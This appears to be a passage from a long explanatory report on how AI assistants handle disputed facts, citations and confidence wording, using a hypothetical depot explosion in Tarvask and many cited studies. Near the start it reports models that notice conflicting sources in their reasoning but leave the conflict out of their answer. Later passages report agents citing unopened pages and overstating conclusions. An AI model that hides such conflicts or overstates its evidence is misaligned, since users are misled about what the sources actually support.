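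### Conflicts that the reader never sees

Newer models don't necessarily handle conflicting evidence better. In one test in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.1's score fell from 90% to 47% when the sources conflicted, while GPT-4o's fell from 88% to 54%. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar weakness in research agents, which search and read many documents before writing a report. The researchers kept all the truthful records and added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer. The agents often accepted that answer without working out the correct one from the records. In a war, the added document could be a ministry's press release with a round casualty figure, and the truthful records could be pages of hospital lists.

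Models can also detect a conflict and leave it out of the answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested five models on documents that contradicted what they had learned. Most often, the model followed the document without registering a conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned conflicts most often. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned them much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. All five were less likely to mention a conflict when they changed their answer to follow the document than when they rejected it.

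*Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports that researchers could tell from a model's internal activity which of two conflicting documents it would follow, and could change that choice. They had less success making the model disclose the disagreement. Developers therefore can't assume a model that handles conflicts well will also tell the user about them.

### Verdict or side by side?

An assistant that has recognised a factual dispute must decide whether to say which account is better supported or only report both. False balance means presenting accounts as equally supported when the evidence favours one. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) cites a warning from science communication research that presenting settled science as a two-sided debate weakens public awareness of the consensus. In a war, false balance rewards lying, because an army that shells a monastery can make a known fact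 look disputed just by blaming the enemy. False balance also fails users who ask because they have no time to compare the evidence themselves.

A user's doubts are not a good reason for an assistant to give a more balanced answer. Cheon tested three small open-weight models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that sceptical users did not push them into false balance. On climate, Llama used language asserting the consensus roughly three times as often when the user was sceptical. On vaccines, though, it rebutted myths less firmly for sceptical users.

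The case against early verdicts is that they rely on whoever published first, and an assistant may repeat a mistaken one to thousands of people in separate conversations. Unlike a newspaper, which can correct its article, the assistant usually can't reach someone who has closed the chat. A verdict may also favour whichever party has filled the search results, and if the answer leaves out the rejected account, the reader has no reason to check. Calling an account misinformation too early would also help suppress minority viewpoints, a risk that Khatri and colleagues warn could come from cheap conflict classification.

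Which of these arguments applies depends on the evidence. To decide, an assistant should ask whether it has evidence, beyond a party's statements in its own favour, that would be unlikely to exist if the other account were true. The odds calculation in the previous section shows how strong such evidence is. The assistant should also ask whether its conclusion would still hold if the strongest piece of evidence turned out to be false.

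Suppose more evidence about Tarvask emerges over several weeks:

| What the assistant has found | What it should say |
|---|---|
| Only the statements of the two parties | The government blames a gas leak and the rebels claim a drone strike. No outside investigator has reached the depot, so the cause is unknown. |
| A satellite picture that shows the fire starting far from any gas pipe | The evidence leans towards a drone strike, but it rests on one picture. The government still blames a gas leak. |
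| The picture, drone parts recovered by outside investigators, and gas company records showing that the supply was off that day | A drone strike is much better supported. The government blames a gas leak, but the supply was off that day. |

The last answer still reports the government's claim but doesn't give it equal standing. The middle answer is useful because an assistant often has some evidence, but not enough to reach a conclusion.

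Nie and colleagues built a similar rule into their system, which tests whether a conflict reflects a real change in the facts or a manipulated account. It accepts an explanation only if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 and beats the next best by at least 0.25. Otherwise, it marks the conflict as unresolved. In a test with 600 unresolved conflicts, ordinary retrieval gave a verdict every time, compared with 35% of cases for a language model asked to judge directly and 11.3% for their system. The researchers constructed these cases themselves and used small models, so the rates may not carry over to war reporting. The system also answered fewer questions.

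An assistant should apply the test to each claim separately, because parties to a conflict usually agree on something. Both sides say that the Tarvask depot exploded. The ministry's earthquake death toll of 1,900 and the relief agency's 2,600 both support saying that at least 1,900 people died. The assistant can state these points plainly and compare the sources only where they disagree.

An assistant that presents conflicting accounts side by side should say which source takes which position. The grading rules in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* require this, and fail an answer that says only "Some sources say yes, others say no". One account also shouldn't look stronger just because it gets more space or more forceful language. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes an instruction that tells a model to weigh the strongest evidence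 on both sides and not to accept a conclusion because the document is longer or more forceful.

A serious objection to this test is that it helps a party that keeps investigators out. As long as the army closes Tarvask, nobody can find drone parts, and the government's account still counts as equally well supported as the rebels'. Lowering the standard of proof for the rebels would not solve this, because they could be lying too. The closure is weak evidence, since an army might seal off a burning fuel depot whatever caused the fire. But the assistant can say who closed the city, and that inspecting the depot could help establish what caused the fire.

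## Linking each statement to its source

Even when an assistant describes a dispute correctly, it should link each claim to its source so that readers can check it. In an answer about Tarvask, the sentence on the gas leak should link to the government's statement, and the sentence on the drone should link to the rebels' statement. If those links are missing or lead to unrelated pages, readers can't tell a careful answer from an invented one.

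### Three ways to attach a link

In many systems the model writes its citations as it goes. The developer numbers the passages, the model puts a number after each sentence, and the software turns the numbers into links. The model generates these numbers as it does words, by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can cite the wrong passage, though the link still leads to a real page. A model that writes out a web address itself can make one up. Journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) found invented links from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, some of which seemed to lead to the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that on polarising subjects, readers who followed such a link would think it had removed an article without explanation.

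A second method is to write the whole answer first and look for support afterwards. The system compares each finished sentence with the passages and links the closest match. This can give almost every sentence a link, but a passage can resemble a sentence without supporting it. A crude matching program would cite "The government denied that a drone hit the depot" as evidence for "A drone hit the depot". If the model wrote a sentence from memory, the program may also find a page that happens to agree, making the sentence appear to be based on that page.

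In the third method, the system first chooses passages and then writes each sentence from them, an approach that Slobodkin and colleagues called "attribute first, then generate" in 2024. The links are more reliable because each sentence starts from its evidence. Most mistakes happen during selection. If the system picks out "at least twelve people died" but leaves behind "the governor's office said", the answer will link to the correct source but omit who made the claim.

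*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a comparison between adding citations while writing and adding them afterwards. The comparison found a consistent trade-off between how many statements get a citation and how many of the citations are correct.

### Recall and precision

In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed a test of whether a source supports a statement, called "attributable to identified sources". A statement passes if an ordinary reader, shown the source, would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]". Because the test measures support rather than truth, a false statement can pass if the source contains the same falsehood, and a true one fails if the source doesn't mention it.

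Two scores extend the test to a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an answer about Tarvask contains eight statements and ten citations:

| Statements | Citations on each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One, which supports it | Supported |
| 2 | Two, which both support it | Supported |
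| 1 | Two, neither of which supports it | Unsupported |
| 1 | None | Unsupported |

Six of the eight statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Eight of the ten citations help support their statements, so precision is 80%. An assistant could raise its precision by citing sources only for its safest statements, but this would lower its recall. Neither score accounts for how important each statement is. If the two unsupported statements are the death toll and the cause of the explosion, the scores are the same even though the answer lacks support for what the user wanted to know.

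The first large tests gave poor results. In 2023, Liu and colleagues at Stanford asked people to check answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of statements (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (precision). Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. The same year, Gao and colleagues at Princeton released ALCE, a set of questions and documents for scoring citations automatically. A second model judges whether each statement follows from the pages cited for it. On ALCE's open-ended questions, even the best models' answers lacked full citation support about half the time.

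Researchers still use these two measures but apply them differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, gives an uncited factual claim a recall of zero, but accepts a citation as relevant if the page supports some key points of the statement. Under that rule, a page confirming only that the depot burned would count as a relevant citation for "A drone set the depot on fire." The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) are stricter. They include a separate verdict for partial support, and they require graders to judge whether the cited page supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true, so a better source found later can't change the verdict on a bad citation.

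A percentage can also leave out many of the statements in an answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) split Google's AI Overviews on medical questions into 24,060 statements, but could score only 12,175 against a cited page. For the rest, Google had attached no citation, or the researchers couldn't recover a page that might have supported the statement. One scored statement was advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

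### Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, is the largest recent check of Google's summaries. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages that they could retrieve. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked proper support.

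| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page contains it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The last two rows matter most for disputed events. In both, pages that Google cited contained evidence against the claim. One overview gave 2024 as the release year of the film *Good Grief*, though some of its sources gave 2023 and others 2024.

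The figure of 11% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers didn't read cited videos or social media posts, and some weather pages had changed before they fetched them. If those videos and posts supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because a claim that one cited page contradicts is still in dispute even if a video agrees with it. When NPR asked Google about the figure, Google replied that overviews sometimes draw on several pages. This explains little, since the researchers compared each claim with all the cited pages they could retrieve. If Google drew on pages it didn't cite, readers couldn't check them.

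Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the claims matched them. Claims about politics were consistent with the cited pages more often than average (93.7%), but only 7.5% of political searches produced an overview.

A test by the AI company Oumi gave a much worse result. It used short factual questions from a standard set, and the cited pages supported only 67% of 4,876 claims. TechSpot reports that Google called the test flawed because the questions don't resemble real searches, and notes that Oumi used AI tools for the grading. The question set may explain much of the gap, since obscure facts are harder to find on a page and a model may have learned them in training. Most of the unsupported claims were in overviews that had answered the question correctly, so the 67% doesn't measure accuracy. The Decoder reports that when Google moved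 from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, answers became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that the links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Missing support is mostly an inconvenience when a fact is settled, but when a death toll is disputed, the reader has no way other than the links to judge whether the number is reliable.

### Research agents

Research agents write long reports with dozens of citations, which gives them more chances to cite a source incorrectly. Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC checked reports from 14 models to see whether each link opened, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the share that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.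 A reader who opens a link and only glances at the headline will therefore usually assume that the source supports the sentence, and will often be wrong.

The third check was harsh in some respects. The researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. They also checked sentences against each page separately, so a sentence that correctly combined two pages could fail twice. Scores on other tests were higher. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

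More searching made the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues raised the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported the facts fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Longer research may also turn up more obscure details, which are harder to support. A long list of sources under a report on a war is therefore weak evidence that the sources have been matched to the text.

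### What the broadcasters found

Automated graders can miss problems a journalist would notice, such as a satirical column cited as news. In the EBU's study, which the BBC led, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced the answers in May and June 2025. The main results are based on 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

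The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of these answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, affecting 31% of the answers, followed by accuracy issues at 20% and missing context at 14%. A sourcing issue could be a link that didn't support the claim, a false statement about where the claim came from, or no link at all.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
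|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Excluding Gemini, the sourcing figure would have been about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links with nothing from CBC. The test may have encouraged such claims, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster. Users who don't make that request might see these claims less often.

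Finland's Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give the impression of research but don't support the text. When NRK asked Perplexity how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, it listed 19 pages and referred to three of them. That question was among the hardest in the study. 47% of the answers to it had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 14% for a question about where Elon Musk is from.

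The broadcasters have a stake in these results, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work and more prominent links to it. The models tested are also old now. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first test, in December 2024, to 37% in this one. Copilot's sourcing improved most and Gemini's didn't improve, according to Gizmodo. A new round would show whether the gains have continued. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the October 2025 figures the following July. The EBU also published a toolkit that describes what a good answer to a news question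 looks like.

### Tracing a quotation to its article

A quotation should be the easiest kind of statement to trace, because readers can search for its exact words. In March 2025, the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools a passage from each of 200 news articles and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose passages whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

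The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest at 94%. This is the test mentioned earlier in which ChatGPT Search never abstained. Few people use an assistant this way, and the tools have changed a great deal since, so the rates are weak evidence about today's products. The kinds of mistake still matter, because the EBU's journalists found some of them again.

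Fortune (2025) reported that some tools invented links and others cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A copy may lack a correction that the original publisher added later, and it hides where the report came from. Checking whether the linked text supports a statement can miss both problems, because the copy repeats the article's words.

### Right page, wrong reason

Sometimes the linked page fully supports a sentence that the model took from somewhere else. Researchers call such a citation correct but not faithful. (The terms aren't settled: *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) calls a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, which is what others mean by correct.)

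Attaching a source after an answer is written can make a guess based on past events look like a finding about the event in question. Suppose a model has learned from years of news reports that the army in some war often shells hospitals. When a hospital burns and someone asks who was responsible, the model writes "The army shelled the hospital" because similar reports usually blamed the army. The system then finds a page in which a rebel spokesman blames the army and links to it. The spokesman may well be right, but the model would have given the same answer whoever had hit the hospital.

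Recall and precision can't show whether the model relied on the page it cites, because they compare only the sentence and the page. One test is to remove the cited page, or change the fact on it, and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that page, though another page with the same fact could also explain the result. Wallat and colleagues tried to measure this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) and concluded that up to 57% of the citations they studied were unfaithful. Their experiment is too narrow to give a rate for current assistants.

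Newer evidence shows that agents often cite pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the records of two agents that wrote 65 reports each. GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Snippets come from the cited page, so these citations may still be faithful. But an agent that has read only "A drone struck the depot, rebels said" wouldn't know if the next paragraph reported that a broken gas valve had been found.

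### Who made the claim

News reports are full of other people's claims, and an assistant can lose track of whose they are. The EBU's journalists collected many examples:

| What the source contained | What the assistant wrote |
|---|---|
| The White House's explanation of how it set its tariffs, which several economists had rejected | Copilot gave the explanation as fact |
| An interview in which the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra praised NATO | Copilot stated that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history |
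| A researcher at Imperial College London saying that climate change had raised the risk of fires in Los Angeles | Copilot credited "an analysis by ZDFheute", the German news service that quoted the researcher |
| A Ukrainian minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | ChatGPT credited the words to President Zelensky |

In the first two cases, "X says Y" becomes "Y". A system that shortens text can easily make this mistake, because removing the speaker saves words and leaves a sentence that reads well. A grader can also miss it, since the page does contain Y.

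In a dispute, removing the attribution changes what the answer claims. An article quoting the defence ministry is excellent evidence that the ministry blames a gas leak but, as the earlier calculation showed, almost no evidence that gas leaked. If the sentence leaves out the ministry, the link seems to prove that gas leaked.

In the ZDFheute case, the assistant attributed the claim to the outlet that carried it instead of the speaker. Readers then judge the claim by the broadcaster's reputation, which may be much better than the speaker's. This does little harm when the claim is a scientist's view on fires. But when an outlet quotes an army spokesman on a strike, the same mistake makes one side's statement look like independent reporting. It can also make the outlet seem partisan. For example, in an answer about Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, Gemini wrote of "critics, including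 SVT", although the Swedish broadcaster had only reported other people's criticism.

Only 6% of the answers had a significant problem with separating opinion from fact, far fewer than had sourcing problems. But many of the questions, such as whether Türkiye is in the EU, involved few contested claims that the assistants could mishandle, whereas an answer about a war may contain one in every sentence.

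An assistant can even attribute a denial to a source that never made one. Perplexity found nothing on the site of Georgia's public broadcaster about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made one. It treated the lack of coverage as a denial, much as ChatGPT had done with its missing record of Maduro's capture.

Naming a source doesn't help if the source never made the claim. In NPR's test, the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a 2025 report by the French magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine, and the assistant had apparently copied the attribution along with the story. It should have looked for the report on the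 magazine's site. If it couldn't find the report there, it could have written that a video attributes the claim to *Le Point* but that it found no such article.

### When every citation is right

An assistant might give this answer about Tarvask: "The depot exploded on Monday. Gas had been leaking from a pipe beside the tanks. Engineers had asked for repairs in the spring." Each sentence links to a news article that contains it, so recall and precision are both 100%. But all three articles take their information from the energy ministry, and the answer leaves out the rebels' claim, an omission that neither score measures.

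Singha Roy and colleagues built a measure for this kind of fault, which they call smoothing. A conclusion is smoothed when some of the evidence supports it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searches the cited documents for support and a second searches them for anything that limits or contradicts it. The system groups the results by topic so it can compare findings on the same point. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

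On one set of research questions, 29% of GPT-5.6 Luna's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These shares may be too high, because a human reviewer agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The questions were also academic, and nobody had tried to plant a false account among the documents. The second agent could search only the cited documents, so if the question were about a war, it would find nothing wrong with an answer that cited only one side.

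The researchers then tried two remedies. They gave the model the full text of the pages it had cited, and they told it to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. Each helped a little by itself, but together they cut the share of misleading conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. Telling a model to be careful works much better when it can also read the qualifications in its sources.

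When accounts of an event conflict, naming the source of each claim in the sentence adds a safeguard beyond the links. The answer about Tarvask could read: "The depot exploded on Monday. The energy ministry says gas had been leaking from a pipe beside the tanks and that engineers had asked for repairs in the spring. A rebel group says it hit the depot with a drone. No outside investigator has reached the site." The links to the ministry's claims can stay the same, but the reader can now see without opening them that the case for a leak comes from one interested party. The attribution also remains when someone copies the text into a message, takes a screenshot, or finds that the linked page has disappeared.

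Attribution makes answers longer and can cast doubt on things nobody disputes. "According to the energy ministry, the depot exploded" suggests that it might not have. Attribution can also let an assistant repeat a claim it has good reason to think false, because "the ministry says" is accurate even if the ministry's case is weak. Vague forms such as "reports say" add length without identifying the source. An assistant should therefore name the speaker only for contested claims, and mention any strong evidence against what the speaker says. Where the outlet matters too, as when only one agency heard the statement, the sentence can name both speaker and outlet: "the governor's office told Northern Wire that at least twelve people had died."

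## Putting confidence into words

An assistant that names the source of each contested claim still has to tell readers how much to trust that claim. It usually uses ordinary words such as "likely" or "possibly", but people disagree about what those words mean, as intelligence analysts discovered more than seventy years ago.

### Words with fixed meanings

In a March 1951 estimate, US intelligence officials concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20%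 to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary for odds. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the odds and kept five terms: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (about 75%), "chances about even", "probably not" (about 30%) and "almost certainly not" (about 7%). They reserved "possible" for things whose odds they couldn't estimate, and banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", replied that many readers would miss such exact meanings anyway. The poets had a point, since David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported general agreement on "probable" and its near-equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

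The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now sets the vocabulary for their analysts. Its 2015 directive *Analytic Standards*, usually cited as ICD 203, gives a range of probabilities for each of seven terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale.

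| US intelligence term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

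An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. An assistant that quotes either kind of report should give the percentage range along with the word.

A fixed scale also helps only if people use it. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited followed the ODNI scale, and proposes replacing its seven bands with four. The writer complains that analysts have to judge probabilities in steps of five points, which is an overstatement because the bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points wide. But the complaint that people argue too long over "likely" and "very likely" is believable, and an assistant with three news reports has even less basis for choosing between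 them.

### How likely, and on what evidence

Under ODNI's directive, analysts make two separate judgements, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability that the claim is true. Confidence is the analyst's view of the basis for that probability, including the number and quality of sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a likelihood and a level such as "high confidence" in the same sentence. But the directive doesn't define the confidence levels, so two analysts can attach the same level to very different evidence.

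The IPCC rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, separately rates the agreement as low, medium or high, then combines the two ratings into a level of confidence. This suits disputed events, because a large amount of good evidence can still conflict. But agreement should raise confidence only when the sources are independent.

A contested claim needs both judgements because different kinds of evidence can lead to the same probability. Suppose an assistant starts with even odds on whether a drone hit the depot in Tarvask. It then finds one satellite picture that is 2.5 times as likely to exist if a drone hit the depot as if one didn't. The probability of a drone strike rises to 71%. If it instead finds five independent signs, each 1.2 times as likely after a drone strike, multiplying even odds by 1.2 five times also gives about 2.5 to 1, or 71%.

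If the satellite picture turns out to show a different depot, the estimate based on it falls back to 50%. If one of the five signs turns out to be worthless, the estimate based on them falls only to 67%. "Probably a drone" describes both estimates, even though a single discovery could undo the one based on the picture. With the picture, someone who can wait a day before sharing the news has a good reason to do so.

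The assistant can use one sentence to say how likely an explanation is and another to say how strong the evidence is: "A drone strike is likely. That estimate rests on a single satellite picture, which nobody has independently confirmed."

Before the picture appears, the assistant has only the two parties' statements, so it is better to follow Kent's rule for "possible" and say, "A gas leak and a drone strike are both possible, and there isn't enough evidence to say which is more likely." "Roughly even chance" would be misleading because on the ODNI scale it means a probability of 45% to 55%, an estimate someone might make after a thorough investigation. The assistant has done no such investigation, and its even odds were only a starting point.

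### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that if an assistant gives 80% confidence to each answer in a group, about 80% of them should be right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort statements into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the confidence and the share that proved true, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

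expected calibration error = sum over groups of (statements in the group ÷ all statements) × |share true − stated confidence|

Suppose an assistant calls 50 claims "likely", testers read the word as 70%, and 30 of the claims, or 60%, prove true. The gap is 10 points. If these are the only claims in the test, the expected calibration error is also 10 points. Suppose the assistant also calls 150 claims "almost certain", testers read this as 97%, and 141, or 94%, prove true. That group has a gap of 3 points, and the expected calibration error over all 200 claims is (50 × 10 + 150 × 3) ÷ 200, or 4.75 points.

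The result depends on the number that testers assign to "likely". For the 50 claims, the gap would be 7.5 points using the midpoint of ODNI's range (67.5%) and 23 points using the midpoint of the IPCC's (83%). A sample of 50 is also small, so an assistant whose "likely" claims come true 70% of the time would still get 30 or fewer right about one time in twelve.

The Brier score judges each statement separately:

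Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one

Lower scores are better. In the example, each of the 30 true claims adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the 20 false ones adds 0.7² = 0.49. The total is 12.5, and dividing by 50 gives a score of 0.25. An assistant that answered "50%" every time would also score 0.25, so by this measure "likely" was no more useful to the reader.

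The Brier score also reflects how well an assistant separates true claims from false ones, which the calibration error does not. If 30 of the 50 claims are true, an assistant that said "60%" about all of them would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, but it would not help readers tell which claims are true. Another assistant might give 80% to 25 of the claims, of which 20 prove true, and 40% to the other 25, of which 10 do. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.20, because it partly separated the true claims from the false ones.

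### Sounding as sure as the model is

Calibration compares an assistant's words with the facts. In 2024, Yona and colleagues instead compared models' wording with the models' own uncertainty, and found that models often answered decisively when their confidence was low. An answer expresses a model's confidence faithfully if its wording is about as firm as that confidence, whether or not the answer is true.

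Researchers usually estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. If 12 of 20 answers about Tarvask give a gas leak as the cause and 8 give a drone, the model's confidence in the leak is about 60%. "A gas leak destroyed the depot" overstates that confidence, while "it was probably a gas leak" roughly matches it, even if investigators later find pieces of a drone.

This measure is especially practical for breaking news because nobody needs to know the truth to apply it. Its serious weakness is that it measures only how stable the model's answer is, and a stable answer can rest on bad evidence. If a search returns only copies of the government's statement, all 20 answers may give a gas leak as the cause, and "a gas leak certainly destroyed the depot" would get a perfect score for faithfulness. A party that floods the search results with a false account can therefore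 make an assistant state it with certainty and still score well.

### What models mean by "likely"

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the vocabularies people and models use to express uncertainty. The researchers took 115 expressions from earlier psychological research, with an average of 336 human ratings each. They then asked models to answer test questions and express their uncertainty in words. Their method, VOCAL, gives each phrase the number that best predicts whether answers containing it are right. It also pulls the numbers for similarly spelled phrases closer together, so that rare phrases don't get extreme values.

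These are some of the results for GPT-4o on one set of science questions:

| Phrase | People's average reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

In GPT-4o's answers, "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "very likely", the opposite of what a reader would expect. The fitted values describe one old model on one set of questions, and the zero for "likely" may come from only a few answers, so they don't show that GPT-4o is always wrong when it uses that word. Duan and colleagues also report that models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do.

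People's average for "likely" is just below the bottom of the IPCC's range for the term, and their average for "very likely" is about five points below the bottom of its range. Many readers will therefore take the IPCC's terms as less certain than the IPCC intends. ODNI's ranges for the same two terms include the human averages.

Ranking a model's answers by reading its hedges as if a person had written them can be worse than guessing. On a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers ranked GPT-4o's answers using the values people give to hedges. A right answer ranked above a wrong one only 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the fitted values raised this to about 60%.

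*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) comes closest to testing the two judgements that ODNI asks for. The researchers made up 100 forecasts, each a cluster of probabilities. The centre of the cluster showed how likely the event was, and its tightness showed how certain the forecast was. They gave nine models 100 values drawn from each cluster, in stories about floods, cancer, gambling and other subjects. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for certainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

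The researchers scored calibration from 0 to 1 by checking whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same input. It scored 0.37 on certainty, where no model scored above 0.40. Most models used mild phrases such as "somewhat certain" however spread out the values were. They did no better when the researchers gave them the centre and tightness of each cluster as numbers, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failure.

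The certainty scores are probably too low. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the phrases with the actual spread of the values. The main score also penalised models for leaving phrases unused, but it was reasonable for a model never to call these forecasts "completely uncertain", because even in the loosest clusters about 95% of the values were within 14 points of the centre.

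Even so, these results suggest that a strong model is much more reliable at stating how likely something is than at rating the evidence. An assistant should therefore describe the evidence concretely. "One satellite picture" and "two ministries and no outside witness" are more informative than "moderate confidence", and the reader can check them.

A model could use hedges differently from people and still be informative if it used each one at a consistent level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and questions from 11 collections. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence from the share of repeated answers that didn't contradict it, then averaged these estimates for each hedge.

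Within one collection, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 points. When the researchers applied an average from one collection to another, the error was 12 to 29 points, with GPT-5's error rising from 11 to 26. Models also often used different hedges, such as "probably" and "possibly", for much the same confidence.

Models did seem to rank phrases in a similar order across collections, but for most models this was largely because they ranked hedged and unhedged sentences differently. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, but it fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from which hedge it picks.

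### Why training rewards confident answers

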